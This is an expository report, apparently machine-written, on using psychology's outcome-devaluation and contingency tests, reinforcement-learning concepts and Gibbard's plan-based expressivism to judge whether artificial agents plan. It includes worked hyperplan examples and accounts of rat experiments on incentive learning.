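# Goal-directed versus habitual control as a test of whether artificial agents plan

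## Habits, goal-directed actions and the question put to artificial agents

Psychologists who study animal learning distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, usually with the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat may press because it wants a pellet and expects pressing to produce one, or because the lever itself triggers pressing after hundreds of rewarded presses. The behavior looks the same in both cases, and the difference shows only when something changes, such as when the rat has just eaten its fill or pellets start to arrive without a press.

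Since the 1980s, experimenters have used such changes to determine whether a behaviour is habitual or goal-directed. The same question arises for an artificial agent, meaning a program that takes actions and receives their results. Its actions may reliably lead to a result even though no representation of that result influences the choice. Researchers can use the experimenters' method to test whether such a program plans.

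### What the rat learns

The rat's learning is instrumental, meaning that what the animal does determines what it gets. Pavlov's dog, by contrast, got its food after the bell whatever it did. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) traces the two readings of the lever press to an old dispute between Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike held that the rat learns a stimulus-response association, a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. On his view, the food strengthens this link but is not part of what the rat learns. Tolman held that the rat gains action-outcome knowledge, namely that pressing brings food.

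Tolman's side had some good early evidence. Rats that had explored a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they had learned something about the layout before there was any food to reinforce it. But maze results are hard to interpret. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, point out that navigation may depend on specialized mechanisms for geometry, or on a simple tendency to approach things, which is partly why the field moved to lever-pressing experiments.

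Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which two groups of thirsty rats learned to press a lever, one for water and the other for a sodium solution. Neither group was short of salt during training. The experimenters then deprived both groups of salt and gave them the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. The rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed harder. They hadn't needed salt during training, so it is hard to see how it could have reinforced pressing more strongly than water did. Apparently they had learned what the lever produced and used that knowledge only when they needed salt.

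A goal-directed action is one that an agent performs because it represents the action as causing an outcome and currently values that outcome. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response earned reward there before, whatever its outcome is now worth. Usage has been stable, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) still gives the common definition of habits in cognitive neuroscience as automatic behaviour that stimuli trigger without a representation of a current goal driving it.

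*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) gives the everyday explanation of why a rat presses a lever, which is that it believes food will follow and it wants food. The rat needs both the belief and the desire to have a reason to press that particular lever, and each of the two standard tests of goal-directed action targets one of them. Outcome devaluation targets the desire by making the food worthless, and contingency degradation targets the belief by making food equally likely with or without a press. A goal-directed rat should press less in both cases.

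After moderate training, rats work much less for a food that has lost its value, but after extensive training they tend to carry on. Drummond and Niv compare this to a driver who has moved house and, deep in conversation, takes the turn for the old address. They also warn against thinking of habits as crude. A habit can depend on very fine features of the situation, so a person walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct corner. An artificial agent with a large stock of good habits would likewise behave smoothly, with good timing and sensitivity to context, so such behaviour can't count as evidence of a goal.

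The terms "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe particular actions in particular situations better than they describe a whole agent. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, fed them until they were full, and tested them without food. The rats kept pressing the lever but mostly did not go on to pull the chain. Drummond and Niv interpret this as habitual control of the lever press and goal-directed control of the chain pull, moments apart in the same animal.

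The tests are also lopsided in what they can show. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define an action as goal-directed when it demonstrably responds both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in their value. Adopting that definition for machines would assume the point in doubt, that passing the tests reveals the right inner cause. Their account of failure, however, applies directly to machines. An animal that doesn't adjust may have a habit, or it may be confused or forgetful, or it may know what the lever does and no longer want the food, yet fail to connect the two facts. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, add that the animal may never have learned what the lever does, or may be trying things out because the rewards have stopped.

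Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, go further and propose that many apparent habits result from planning. With practice, they argue, an agent fuses several actions into one unit and evaluates only the unit's final outcome, ignoring any outcomes along the way. They cite a monkey that had learned a sequence of button presses for a reward and completed the sequence even when the reward arrived partway through. If they are right, an agent that ignores a devalued outcome may still be planning, but over sequences of actions instead of single ones. Either way, failing the test is not enough to show that an agent runs on habit.

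### The same distinction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn from reward, has terms precise enough to describe both a habitual rat and a goal-directed one. Collins (2024) sets out the basic terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* is the agent's situation, such as a lever within the rat's reach and an empty food tray. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as pressing the lever or grooming. Actions lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and an agent's stored estimate of those probabilities is its *transition model*. *Reward* is a number that scores how good a result is. For an animal, the score depends on its condition, since water is worth more to a thirsty rat. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, such as "when the lever is there,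 press it nine times in ten."

*Value* is the total reward that the agent can expect from some point on, with later rewards counting for less:

value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent can store a value, written Q, for each action in each state.

Suppose half of all presses produce a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. Without discounting, a press is worth 0.5. The rat could arrive at that value in two different ways.

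The agent could keep one running score, Q, for pressing. After each press it subtracts the reward it expected from the reward it got, which gives the prediction error, δ = r − Q. It then adds a fraction α of the error to the score, so that Q becomes Q + αδ. (If an action leads to further states, the agent adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward before subtracting.) Over many presses the score settles around 0.5. This is *model-free control*, which means choosing by stored values or action tendencies learned from past reward, without consulting predicted outcomes.

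Alternatively, the rat could store the probability that a press yields a pellet (one half) and the value of a pellet (1), and multiply them when it has to choose. This is *model-based control*, in which an agent chooses by computing what each action would lead to and what that outcome is worth now.

If the pellets then become worthless, for instance because the rat is made ill after eating one away from the lever, the model-based rat computes 0.5 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press, even before it touches the lever again. The model-free rat still has its stored score of 0.5. With α at 0.1, one press for a worthless result lowers the score to 0.45, and ten leave it at about 0.17. Drummond and Niv explain that the rat can't update the score faster because the stored value doesn't separate how often pellets came from how good they were. The score would also be 0.5 if every press had produced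 half a pellet. For the same reason, a model-free driver who hears that the road is closed can't use that information and has to reach the roadblock a few times before learning to avoid it.

Model-free control is useful because it is fast. The agent looks up the action with the highest stored value and takes it. Model-based control has to search through possible futures, which takes time, and small mistakes in the model add up the further ahead it searches. But model-free control needs a great deal of trial and error beforehand.

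The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed equating habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. This mapping has been very productive, but Collins calls it controversial. Watson and colleagues describe a rival view, due to Miller and colleagues, that model-free control is not habit because it still ranks actions by how much reward they have brought, whereas a true habit develops through repetition alone. Watson and colleagues note that this view lacks direct experimental support, so the question remains open. It is therefore safer to use "habit" and "goal-directed" for what causes a behaviour, and "model-free" and "model-based" for ways of computing a choice.

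### Two kinds of artificial agent

Two programs can both play perfect noughts and crosses, even though one searches every possible continuation before it moves and the other looks up each position in a table that a programmer filled in beforehand. Under the original rules, they can play identical games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the search program needs only one altered line to play the new game correctly, while every move in the table was chosen for the old game.

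Anyone can read the code of a program that short and see which is which. The agents of interest here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that are much harder to read. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent.

One is the trial-and-error learner, the closest thing in computing to the laboratory rat. It has never seen any text. It acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated maze, and training strengthens the actions that earn reward.

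The other is a language model equipped with tools. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and the tools let it run code or search the web and then read what came back. Such an agent has two places where the effects of experience can sit. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training determined. The *context* is the text in front of the model at the moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the record of its own actions and their results. A new conversation wipes the context and leaves the weights alone. (Some systems keep a memory file between conversations, but the model reads that file as text, so it counts as context.)

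A rat's learning isn't divided between context and weights in this way, and the division changes what a test means. An experimenter could give a language-model agent a tool called "press lever" and let it press two hundred times in one conversation. Whatever it learned about the lever would then be in the transcript and would be lost when the conversation ended. Or the experimenter could train the agent further, with reward, for thousands of episodes, and the tendency to press would persist in every later conversation. The agent can also learn that the pellets are now worthless in either way, from a sentence in the context or from another round of training. The case most like the driver who has moved house is an agent that has the tendency to press in its weights and gets the news in its context. If the presses and the news are both in the context, an agent that stops pressing has done something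 much less like overcoming a habit.

A language model, unlike a rat, has very likely been trained on textbook accounts of animals and people who stop working for rewards they no longer want. Schulz and Scheuber stress that a model can produce an expected response by extrapolating from such descriptions. A correct response might then show only that the model has continued a familiar kind of story in the usual way.

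### Why an expressivist needs to know

Expressivism holds that moral and other normative judgements, such as "you ought to keep your promise", express states of mind like approval or a plan rather than ordinary factual beliefs. In the American philosopher Allan Gibbard's version, to think that one ought to leave now is, roughly, to plan to leave in circumstances like these. If Gibbard is right, a program that prints "you ought to keep your promise" has made a judgement only if something in it functions as a plan, and the printed sentence isn't enough to show that. Part of a plan's function is to guide action together with beliefs about the facts. Someone who plans to catch the first train will get up at five or at six depending on when they think it leaves. Goal-directed action is somewhat similar, since what the rat believes about the lever and what it wants jointly produce the press. A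 habit isn't produced in this way, so expressivists have reason to take an interest in experiments that distinguish the two.

The question is whether an artificial agent that passes the psychologists' tests has shown that it has a state of the kind Gibbard describes. This report starts with his requirements, because they determine what a test would have to find. It then describes the test procedures, which are outcome devaluation, contingency degradation, and tasks that separate planning from stored values. Next it covers the results for agents trained by reward and for language-model agents, and the controls that rule out mere continuation of familiar text. The last step, which depends on all of this material, is to judge how far passing the tests is evidence of a plan in Gibbard's sense.

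## What Gibbard's theory requires of a state that guides action

Gibbard builds his theory in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) around the phrase "the thing to do". He stipulates that concluding that fleeing a building is the thing to do just means deciding to flee. Someone who calls fleeing the thing to do expresses that decision and doesn't ascribe a special property to fleeing. Because Gibbard stipulates this usage, he can't be wrong about it. He also hypothesizes that the everyday English "ought" works the same way, as Daskal explains in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2009), and this claim could be wrong. On this hypothesis, a man who concludes that he ought to take a drink because his throat is dry has thereby decided to take one.

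Such a decision is a *planning state*, Gibbard's term for a state that settles what to do in actual or hypothetical circumstances. The theory must cover hypothetical circumstances because many judgements about what people ought to do concern somebody else or a situation that never comes up.

### Planning for someone else's situation

Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, gives the example of belief in natural selection. Our evidence warrants that belief, but the evidence available to David Hume, who died long before Darwin published, did not. To judge this is, roughly, to plan to believe in natural selection if one has our evidence but not if one has Hume's. This is an odd sort of plan, since no one will ever be in Hume's position.

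Daskal shows why Gibbard needs to make a person's identity part of the situation being planned for. Suppose Jeremy plans to take a drink if in a thirsty man's shoes, and Alice plans not to. If being in his shoes meant only having a dry throat, Jeremy could be planning for Jeremy with a dry throat and Alice for Alice with one, and they wouldn't disagree. Gibbard wants them to disagree about what this man should do, so he has each of them plan for the case of being that very man.

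Settling such a case is different from predicting what the other person will do. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard says that he can't stand asparagus but that his wife loves it. For the case of being her, with her tastes, he settles on loving it. For the case of being someone who delights in torturing people, he could predict the delight, but he doesn't settle on it and instead demands a change. In the same reply, he concedes that "planning" was a misleading name for this activity, which is thinking what to do or how to feel if one is a certain person in certain circumstances.

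### Ought, okay and merely picking

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Gibbard (2006) divides thinking what to do into two stages. A person forms preferences among the options and then, if several tie for first place, picks one of them. Someone who couldn't pick would be unable to act when options tied. Only forming preferences is normative thinking, so a person can decide on an act without thinking they ought to do it. To think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do something when doing it is okay and not doing it isn't.

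In *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022), the philosopher Seth Yalcin imagines walking to a couch. He decides to start with his left foot, but he doesn't think he ought to, since the right would do just as well. His decision is therefore more specific than his judgement about what he ought to do, and it is hard to see how the two could be the same state. Yalcin finds passages in Gibbard both for and against treating them as the same. He instead develops a view on which normative judgement is a separate state that merely has a plan-like structure. If he is right, a machine could have plans without making normative judgements, so evidence that it plans would give an expressivist only partial support for saying that it makes them.

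The distinction also matters to an experimenter, because an agent that always takes the left of two levers may have rejected the right one or may be indifferent and just picking. Its choices look the same in both cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to add a very small bonus to the right lever, which should be enough to make an indifferent agent switch.

### Where habit comes in

In the Tanner Lectures, Gibbard describes human beings as products of natural selection, whose knowledge is useful to them only if they also have suitable aims. Knowing where a lion is doesn't help someone who reacts by trying to pet it. The primary questions for a living thing are therefore about what to do. But Gibbard thinks most organisms don't address those questions in any full-bodied sense. A dog that runs after a squirrel hasn't settled any question about what to do, and Gibbard adds that people too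 often "just act out of habit or emotion".

Gibbard isn't using "habit" in the psychologists' sense, and he mentions no devaluation experiments. By the psychologists' tests, a moderately trained rat is goal-directed, and a dog might well be too. Yet Gibbard separates dogs from people, who on his account have unusually refined social emotions and a language in which they make judgements. So by "planning" he probably means more than goal-directed action in the laboratory sense.

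The remark also shows that a planner can have habits, since people have plenty of them. A harder case is the person who thinks he ought to stand up to a bully, could do it, and doesn't. In a passage Yalcin quotes, Gibbard answers that such a person is of more than one mind, and that whatever part of him produced the cowardly action had not accepted the plan. The driver who turns off for his old house would fit this description, because he plans to go to the new house but steers toward the old one out of habit.

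This answer makes it harder to test the claim that an agent has a plan. If an experimenter can attribute any failure to a part of the mind that never accepted the plan, no single failure counts against the claim. It can only be tested over many cases, by asking whether the supposed plan ever affects what the agent does.

### Worlds, hyperplans and pairs

Gibbard's formal model of how plans and beliefs fit together is simple enough to work through by hand. It extends a standard model of belief, which represents a person's beliefs as the set of situations consistent with everything she believes. Someone who believes that it is dark, for example, has ruled out every situation in which it is light.

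To bring in plans, Gibbard pairs each situation with a *hyperplan*, an idealised complete plan that specifies which options are permitted in every possible situation. In the definition Yalcin quotes, a situation s consists of a world, a person in it and a time at which that person has a choice. A hyperplan p assigns to each situation s a non-empty set p(s) of permitted options, drawn from the set a(s) of options open to the person. Since the person is part of the situation, every hyperplan covers Hume's choices and the thirsty man's as well as the planner's own.

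Now take a traveller at an inn who can go on to the next town or stay the night. There are two worlds, one where it is dark and one where it is light. Assume for the moment that a hyperplan always permits exactly one option (Gibbard calls this kind a *strategy*). Then there are four hyperplans:

| Hyperplan | If it is dark | If it is light |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | stay | stay |
| h₂ | stay | go |
| h₃ | go | stay |
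| h₄ | go | go |

Two worlds and four hyperplans make eight pairs, and a traveller with no beliefs about the light and no plans leaves all eight open.

Suppose she adopts the plan "if dark, stay". This rules out h₃ and h₄ and leaves four pairs, with h₁ and h₂ each paired with a dark world and a light one. She hasn't yet settled what to do, because h₂ permits only going in the light world. Then she looks out of the window and sees that it is dark, which removes the two light pairs. Both remaining pairs permit only staying, so she now thinks that staying is the thing to do. The belief alone would not have settled this, since it leaves the dark world paired with all four hyperplans, two of which permit going.

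Her plan covers only the dark, so if she had seen that it was light, she would have been left with both h₁ and h₂ in the light world. Of these, h₁ permits staying and h₂ permits going. If she also plans "if light, go", only h₂ remains, and what she sees out of the window determines what she does.

The numbers change if a hyperplan may permit both options. Each world then has three possibilities (only going, only staying, or either), which makes nine hyperplans and eighteen pairs. If she requires herself to stay in the dark, six pairs remain. Believing that it is dark reduces these to three, all of which require staying. If she thinks only that it would be okay to stay in the dark, twelve pairs remain, because this rules out only the hyperplans that forbid staying there.

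Plans and beliefs can also clash. In his reconstruction of Gibbard's view, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of planning to reach town before nightfall while believing that it is already dark. In the formal model, a hyperplan can only permit options that are open in the situation, and arriving before nightfall isn't open in a dark world, so no pair is compatible with both the plan and the belief. A plan to reach town before nightfall *if it is still light* would be compatible with the belief. The belief that it is dark rules out the unconditional plan, and someone who keeps that plan is committed to thinking that it isn't dark yet. Two plans can clash in the same way, since "if dark, stay" and "if dark, go" together eliminate all eight pairs.

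Crossing out pairs is a good model of learning something new, but it doesn't cover a change of mind. A rat that believed pellets were good food and now finds that they make it ill has to give up that belief, and the pairs eliminated by the belief have to come back. Yalcin describes a case in which the model fails even for ordinary learning. Sherlock Holmes thinks he might still catch a train and that he therefore ought to pack. He also thinks that if it is too late, he needn't. At first, every pair he leaves open calls for packing. When he learns that the train has gone, he can only eliminate more pairs, and the rest will still call for packing. Yet he stops thinking that he ought to pack, even though his views about when packing makes sense haven't changed.

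Yalcin repairs the theory by keeping two separate sets, one of situations for factual beliefs and one of hyperplans for views about what to do, and by letting a hyperplan take the whole body of information as its input. When Holmes learns about the train, his beliefs change but his hyperplans do not. This version is more useful for testing an agent because it separates what the experimenter changes from what is supposed to stay constant.

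### A policy has the same form

A strategy in Gibbard's sense is a function from situations to options, so it is the same kind of mathematical object as a policy in reinforcement learning. The table a programmer fills in for noughts and crosses is a strategy of this kind.

A hyperplan differs from a policy in some details. It can permit several options without attaching probabilities to them, and it covers every situation that anybody might be in, whereas a policy usually covers only those its own agent can reach. But a programmer could in principle extend a policy's table to any number of situations. And anything that behaves regularly follows some strategy that we can write down. A thermostat follows "if the room is below 18 degrees, heat it", but nobody thinks it has decided what to do in cold rooms.

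So the formal model can't be used to identify which agents plan. Yalcin makes a similar observation about sets of possible worlds, which theorists use to model both belief and imagination, although these are different states of mind. Gibbard's own account of hyperplans doesn't provide a criterion either. He explains them as the states of an ideal planner who has decided everything, and so takes planning for granted. He admits that he has no deeper explanation, and replies that his opponents start with an unexplained notion of truth. That may be a fair answer to them, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular program has plans. Deciding that requires looking at how the policy works inside the agent, particularly at what happens between a change in the agent's beliefs and a change in its actions.

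### Four conditions

Gibbard never lists what a state must do inside an agent to count as a planning state. The four conditions below are an interpretation of his texts, and their names are not his. The results are needed to judge whether any test can establish these conditions.

The *combination condition* is that a change in a factual belief alone changes the action the guiding state produces. For example, when the traveller has plans for both dark and light and looks out of the window, her action changes because her belief about the light has changed, even though her plans are the same.

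Taken alone, the condition is too easy to meet. A device with a light sensor and a two-line table ("if dark, stay; if light, go") also changes its action when the light changes, so it passes if an observer is willing to call the sensor reading a belief. But the device can't respond sensibly to information its table doesn't cover.

The guiding state must therefore meet an *open-endedness condition*, which requires it to combine with new beliefs on any relevant subject, not only subjects met in training. If the traveller hears that the bridge is down, or that the innkeeper robs his guests, the news can change what she does even if she has never thought about bridges or thieving innkeepers before. This condition is based on Gibbard's stipulation that a hyperplan covers any occasion for choice one might conceivably be in. Any factual difference between two situations could, in principle, change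 what the hyperplan permits.

No real agent has a hyperplan, but Morton argues in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that the idealisation is worse than unrealistic. Gibbard holds that a person is committed to whatever she would accept in every complete state of belief and planning that she could reach without changing her mind. Morton has no opinion about who the next few prime ministers of Canada will be, and he knows that he has none. If he reached a complete state only by adding opinions, he would have a view about every future prime minister while still believing that he lacked such views, which no sane agent would do. Morton adds that many of our plans exist only because we are limited, and that we would make very different ones if we weren't. For example, someone who never forgot anything wouldn't need a shopping list.

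Morton objects to Gibbard's use of complete states to prove things about the meaning of normative words. He does not refute the smaller claim that plans and beliefs jointly settle what to do, but he gives a good reason not to require completeness. For a finite agent, the open-endedness condition means that no fixed list limits the subjects on which new information can affect its choices. The agent may still need time to work out the consequences, and it may sometimes get them wrong.

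Gibbard adds the restriction that a plan has to be in terms the agent can recognise as applying. "Buy low, sell high" isn't a plan anyone can carry out, because nobody can tell at the time whether a price is low. Similarly, an agent that fails to respond to news it had no means of taking in hasn't violated the condition. An experimenter who changes some fact therefore has to check separately that the agent registered the change.

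The *contingency condition* requires the guiding state to settle what to do in merely hypothetical cases, including another agent's situation. It comes directly from Gibbard's treatment of Hume and of the thirsty man. It is the hardest condition to test in rats, because a rat can show what it would do in a situation only by being put in it.

Yalcin points out an ambiguity in asking what to do in another person's position. This can mean what to do given that person's beliefs, or given the world as the questioner takes it to be. Suppose a second traveller is asleep in a windowless room and thinks it is still light, when it is dark. Going may be the right choice given his information, but staying is the right choice given ours. An agent could settle the case properly with either answer, so a test for this condition has to specify whose information to use. The asparagus example provides another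 check. Someone who only predicts will report that a person who loves torture would enjoy it, while someone who plans for the case of being that person can refuse to endorse the enjoyment.

Lastly, the *exclusion condition* is that the guiding state must rule out incompatible plans and plans the agent believes it can't carry out. Pettit's example of the town and the nightfall shows how a belief excludes a plan, and the plans "if dark, stay" and "if dark, go" show how one plan excludes another. Wishes don't have to meet this condition, since a person can wish to spend the evening in two different towns but can't sensibly plan to.

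This requirement is familiar from general work on planning. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes plans as partial. A plan settles some practical question about the future, but the agent must still find the means, and the plan rules out options that conflict with it. For example, a traveller who plans to be in town tomorrow has to find a horse or a coach, and she can stop considering invitations to lunch at the inn. The norms that govern plans include consistency, a fit between means and ends, and stability over time.

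An experimenter could look for evidence of exclusion by testing whether an agent that has begun to prepare for something stops when it learns that the last step is impossible, as the traveller would stop saddling her horse when she heard about the bridge. The fact that an agent never performs two incompatible actions at once is no evidence of exclusion, because a policy that yields one action at a time guarantees it.

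### Conforming without reasoning

Pettit points out that an agent's beliefs and plans might meet constraints of this kind without the agent having any concept of consistency. Evolution or training might have shaped it so that clashing states never last long together, much as a four-year-old speaks mostly grammatical sentences without knowing what grammar is. The four conditions describe what a guiding state does, and they don't require the agent to understand why the state should do it.

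Gibbard describes people as reasoning their way to decisions, which seems to add a further requirement. His example in the Tanner Lectures is a man who feels a flash of resentment when somebody takes the piece of cake he was hoping for. The man can reason that the other person had as much right to take it as he did, and his resentment may then subside. If it doesn't, and he complains, the others at the table may correct him. So he has a judgement that he can put into words and that other people can argue with. Correcting an agent that conforms blindly would require retraining it or altering it in some other way.

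Reasoning also matters because consistency doesn't determine what to give up. The traveller who plans to arrive before nightfall and thinks it is dark could abandon the plan, or she could doubt the belief and go outside to see whether the darkness is only a storm cloud. A blind mechanism could be set always to drop the plan, or always to drop the weaker state, whereas a reasoner can recognise the clash as a problem and look for a way to resolve it.

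It is less clear how much reasoning Gibbard requires. He says that beings who think and reason about what to do answer questions of ought "at least implicitly" when they settle on what to do, which suggests that they needn't spell anything out. He begins the lectures with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly reach moral conclusions by intuition and then construct a justification. Gibbard doesn't dispute this as psychology. He assumes only that people sometimes reason about moral questions, and sometimes should. If every plan had to come from explicit reasoning, very few human decisions would count as plans.

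More plausibly, an agent with a planning state in Gibbard's full sense must be able to consider what to do when the question becomes pressing, and to change what it does based on its answer. If Haidt is right that people produce reasons just as fluently after the fact, stated reasons are poor evidence of this ability. It would be better evidence if the agent revised its plan or its beliefs when someone pointed out that they clashed, and then acted on the revision.

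## Running an outcome-devaluation test

In the standard outcome-devaluation test, the experimenter trains the agent on two actions that earn different outcomes, then devalues one outcome while neither action is available. After checking that this outcome has lost its value to the agent, the experimenter offers both actions without delivering either outcome.

### Training two actions

Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. If it had learned only to press the lever, a drop in pressing after the pellets became unpleasant would be hard to interpret, because the rat might feel unwell or dislike the chamber where the bad food comes. Either should also reduce chain pulling, so an experimenter can rule them out by comparing the two actions. Experimenters also vary which action earns which food, and which food they devalue, because rats may find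 the lever easier to work or prefer sugar to pellets.

Training should reward actions only some of the time. Watson and colleagues point out that animals soon stop responding once rewards end, so experimenters need partial reward to get enough responses to measure. A common choice is a random-interval schedule, in which the first press after an unpredictable delay earns the food. Dezfouli and colleagues, for example, began by rewarding every press and then used average delays of 15, 30 and finally 60 seconds. The schedule affects the result, since rats on interval schedules become insensitive to devaluation sooner than rats whose reward depends on the number of presses.

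### Devaluing one outcome and checking

Experimenters commonly devalue a food in one of two ways. They let the rat eat its fill just before the test, or they inject it with lithium chloride after it eats the food. The injection makes the rat ill, and after a few such pairings it avoids the food. Feeding is gentler, but it also changes the rat's general state, and Watson and colleagues suggest that this change may itself restore goal-directed control. Researchers looking for habits therefore generally use illness.

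The lever and chain have to be absent during this step. If the rat pressed, ate and then fell ill, the illness could weaken pressing directly, as a punishment would, and even a purely model-free rat would press less afterwards. When the lever is absent, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, namely that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

The experimenter then has to check that the devaluation worked, because a rat that still likes the pellets still has a reason to press for them. In a consumption test, the experimenter gives the rat the food without its having to press and measures how much it eats. In a reacquisition test, pressing the lever earns the food again, and a rat that dislikes the food should press less than one that doesn't. The reacquisition test has to come after the main test.

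People can also rate the food. In *Devaluation insensitivity of event related potentials associated with food cues*, Sambrook, Wills and colleagues asked hungry students to rate eleven foods and chose two that each student liked about equally. Halfway through a choice task, the students ate one of these foods until they wanted no more, then rated both again. At the end, they were given more of the same food as a consumption test. Growing tired of a food removes a person's reason to choose the option that earns it but doesn't give them a reason to switch, so the researchers added a cash prize that the other option was more likely to earn. In the rat procedure, the food that is still valuable provides the reason to switch.

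### Testing without outcomes

The students in that experiment still saw a picture of the food whenever they won a point towards it, so they could learn during the test that a choice now earned something they didn't want. The rat procedure prevents this by withholding all outcomes, which psychologists call testing in extinction.

The model-free rat from the earlier example, whose stored score for pressing sank with each worthless pellet, shows why this matters. Suppose it starts the test with equal scores for the lever and the chain. If the experimenter kept delivering the outcomes, only the lever's score would sink. The rat would come to prefer the chain and would look goal-directed, although it had only learned from the test itself. If no outcomes arrive, ten presses and ten pulls lower both scores equally, so the rat has no reason to prefer either. A preference for the chain must then come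 from what the rat knew before the test. (An artificial agent that goes on learning during its test needs the same precaution.)

Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, cites earlier evidence that withholding outcomes does not destroy the knowledge the experimenter wants to detect. Even after a period in which an animal's response earned nothing, devaluing the outcome it had once earned still selectively reduced that response. Rescorla also raises the possibility that this knowledge weakens and then recovers during the several days that devaluation takes.

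The length of the test matters too. The gap between the two actions is often largest at the start, before the rat gives up on both, so a longer test can make a goal-directed rat look habitual. But a difference can also appear late. Dezfouli and colleagues trained 20 rats to press for sugar solution, with about 450 rewards each, and then made half of them ill after they drank it. In the first five minutes of the test, both groups pressed about equally. In the last five, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less. The same rats would have been classed as habitual or goal-directed depending on which five minutes the experimenter measured. Experimenters should therefore choose the time window before they see the data, and publish the response rates minute by minute.

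### Calculating a score

The result can be summarised in one number:

score = (V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of responses for the outcome that is still valuable, and D is the number for the devalued one. In an invented example, a rat that responds 16 times a minute for the valued outcome and 4 times for the devalued one scores (16 − 4)/(16 + 4), or 0.6. A rat that responds 10 times a minute for each scores 0. A rat that responds only for the valued outcome scores 1, and a negative score means that the rat responds more for the devalued one.

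Dividing by the total keeps an animal from scoring as more goal-directed just because it responds more. A rat with rates of 32 and 8 has twice the raw difference of the rat with 16 and 4, but its score is also 0.6. Watson and colleagues recommend adjusting for overall responding for this reason.

The experimenter should also calculate the score from the end of training and look at the change. If the first rat already had rates of 16 and 4 before devaluation because it preferred that food, its 0.6 is no evidence that devaluation had any effect. Small counts also make the score unreliable. Two responses against one give 0.33, as do 200 against 100, but the first result could easily be due to chance.

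A score near zero is the hardest to interpret. Researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference, but an experiment with too few animals will often miss a real one, and Watson and colleagues note that animal studies are often too small. It helps to report the range of scores compatible with the data. If that range runs from −0.3 to 0.4, the experiment hasn't shown that the animals ignore the outcome's value.

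### What the first rats did

The first experiments of this kind to use illness had only one lever. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press the lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then used illness to give the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. In a test where pressing produced no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

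Because the control group had also acquired an aversion to a food, neither illness nor general disgust can explain the difference. In the second experiment, the two foods alternated strictly within each session, so the rats are unlikely to have associated the place with one food more than the other. Reacquisition tests afterwards confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining explanation is that the rats had learned which food the lever produced.

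A design with two trained actions can establish the same thing within a single animal and has become the usual way to show that an action is goal-directed. It is much less suited to producing habits, as the dispute about long training shows.

### How a planner can fail the test

A rat may know what the lever produces and still fail to adjust, because it hasn't learned that the outcome's value has changed. Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution and for food pellets, then made them thirsty and tested them without outcomes. Thirsty rats should prefer the action that earned the liquid, but these rats did so only if they had previously consumed both outcomes while thirsty. An animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe these experiments in *Incentive learning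 and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* and call this process incentive learning.

Lopez and colleagues then tested the idea by reducing thirst. They let 32 rats taste a sweet or starchy solution, half of them while thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Finally, half of each group got free access to water before a test in which pressing earned nothing. The table gives presses in that test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

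| State at first tasting | State at test | Presses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| thirsty | thirsty | 53% |
| not thirsty | thirsty | 66% |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107% |
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40% |

The rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had tasted the solution in that state before. The others kept pressing at their training rate. All the rats had had the same modest training, so practice can't explain why only some adjusted, even though the steady pressing would look like a habit on its own. When the lever earned the solution again, both groups that weren't thirsty worked less for it, relative to their training rates, than the thirsty groups did. So the solution was worth less to them, but the rats at 107% hadn't discovered this before then.

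Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the effect with hunger and food pellets in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, so it isn't specific to thirst. It doesn't appear to be universal, though, since the salt-deprived rats described at the start of this report pressed harder for sodium even though they hadn't been short of salt in training.

Researchers disagree about whether illness also requires incentive learning. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking sugar solution. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed the lever less. On this account, the illness makes the solution taste bad, but the rat doesn't know that until it drinks some more. But Robert Rescorla found that a single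 illness reduced pressing without a second taste.

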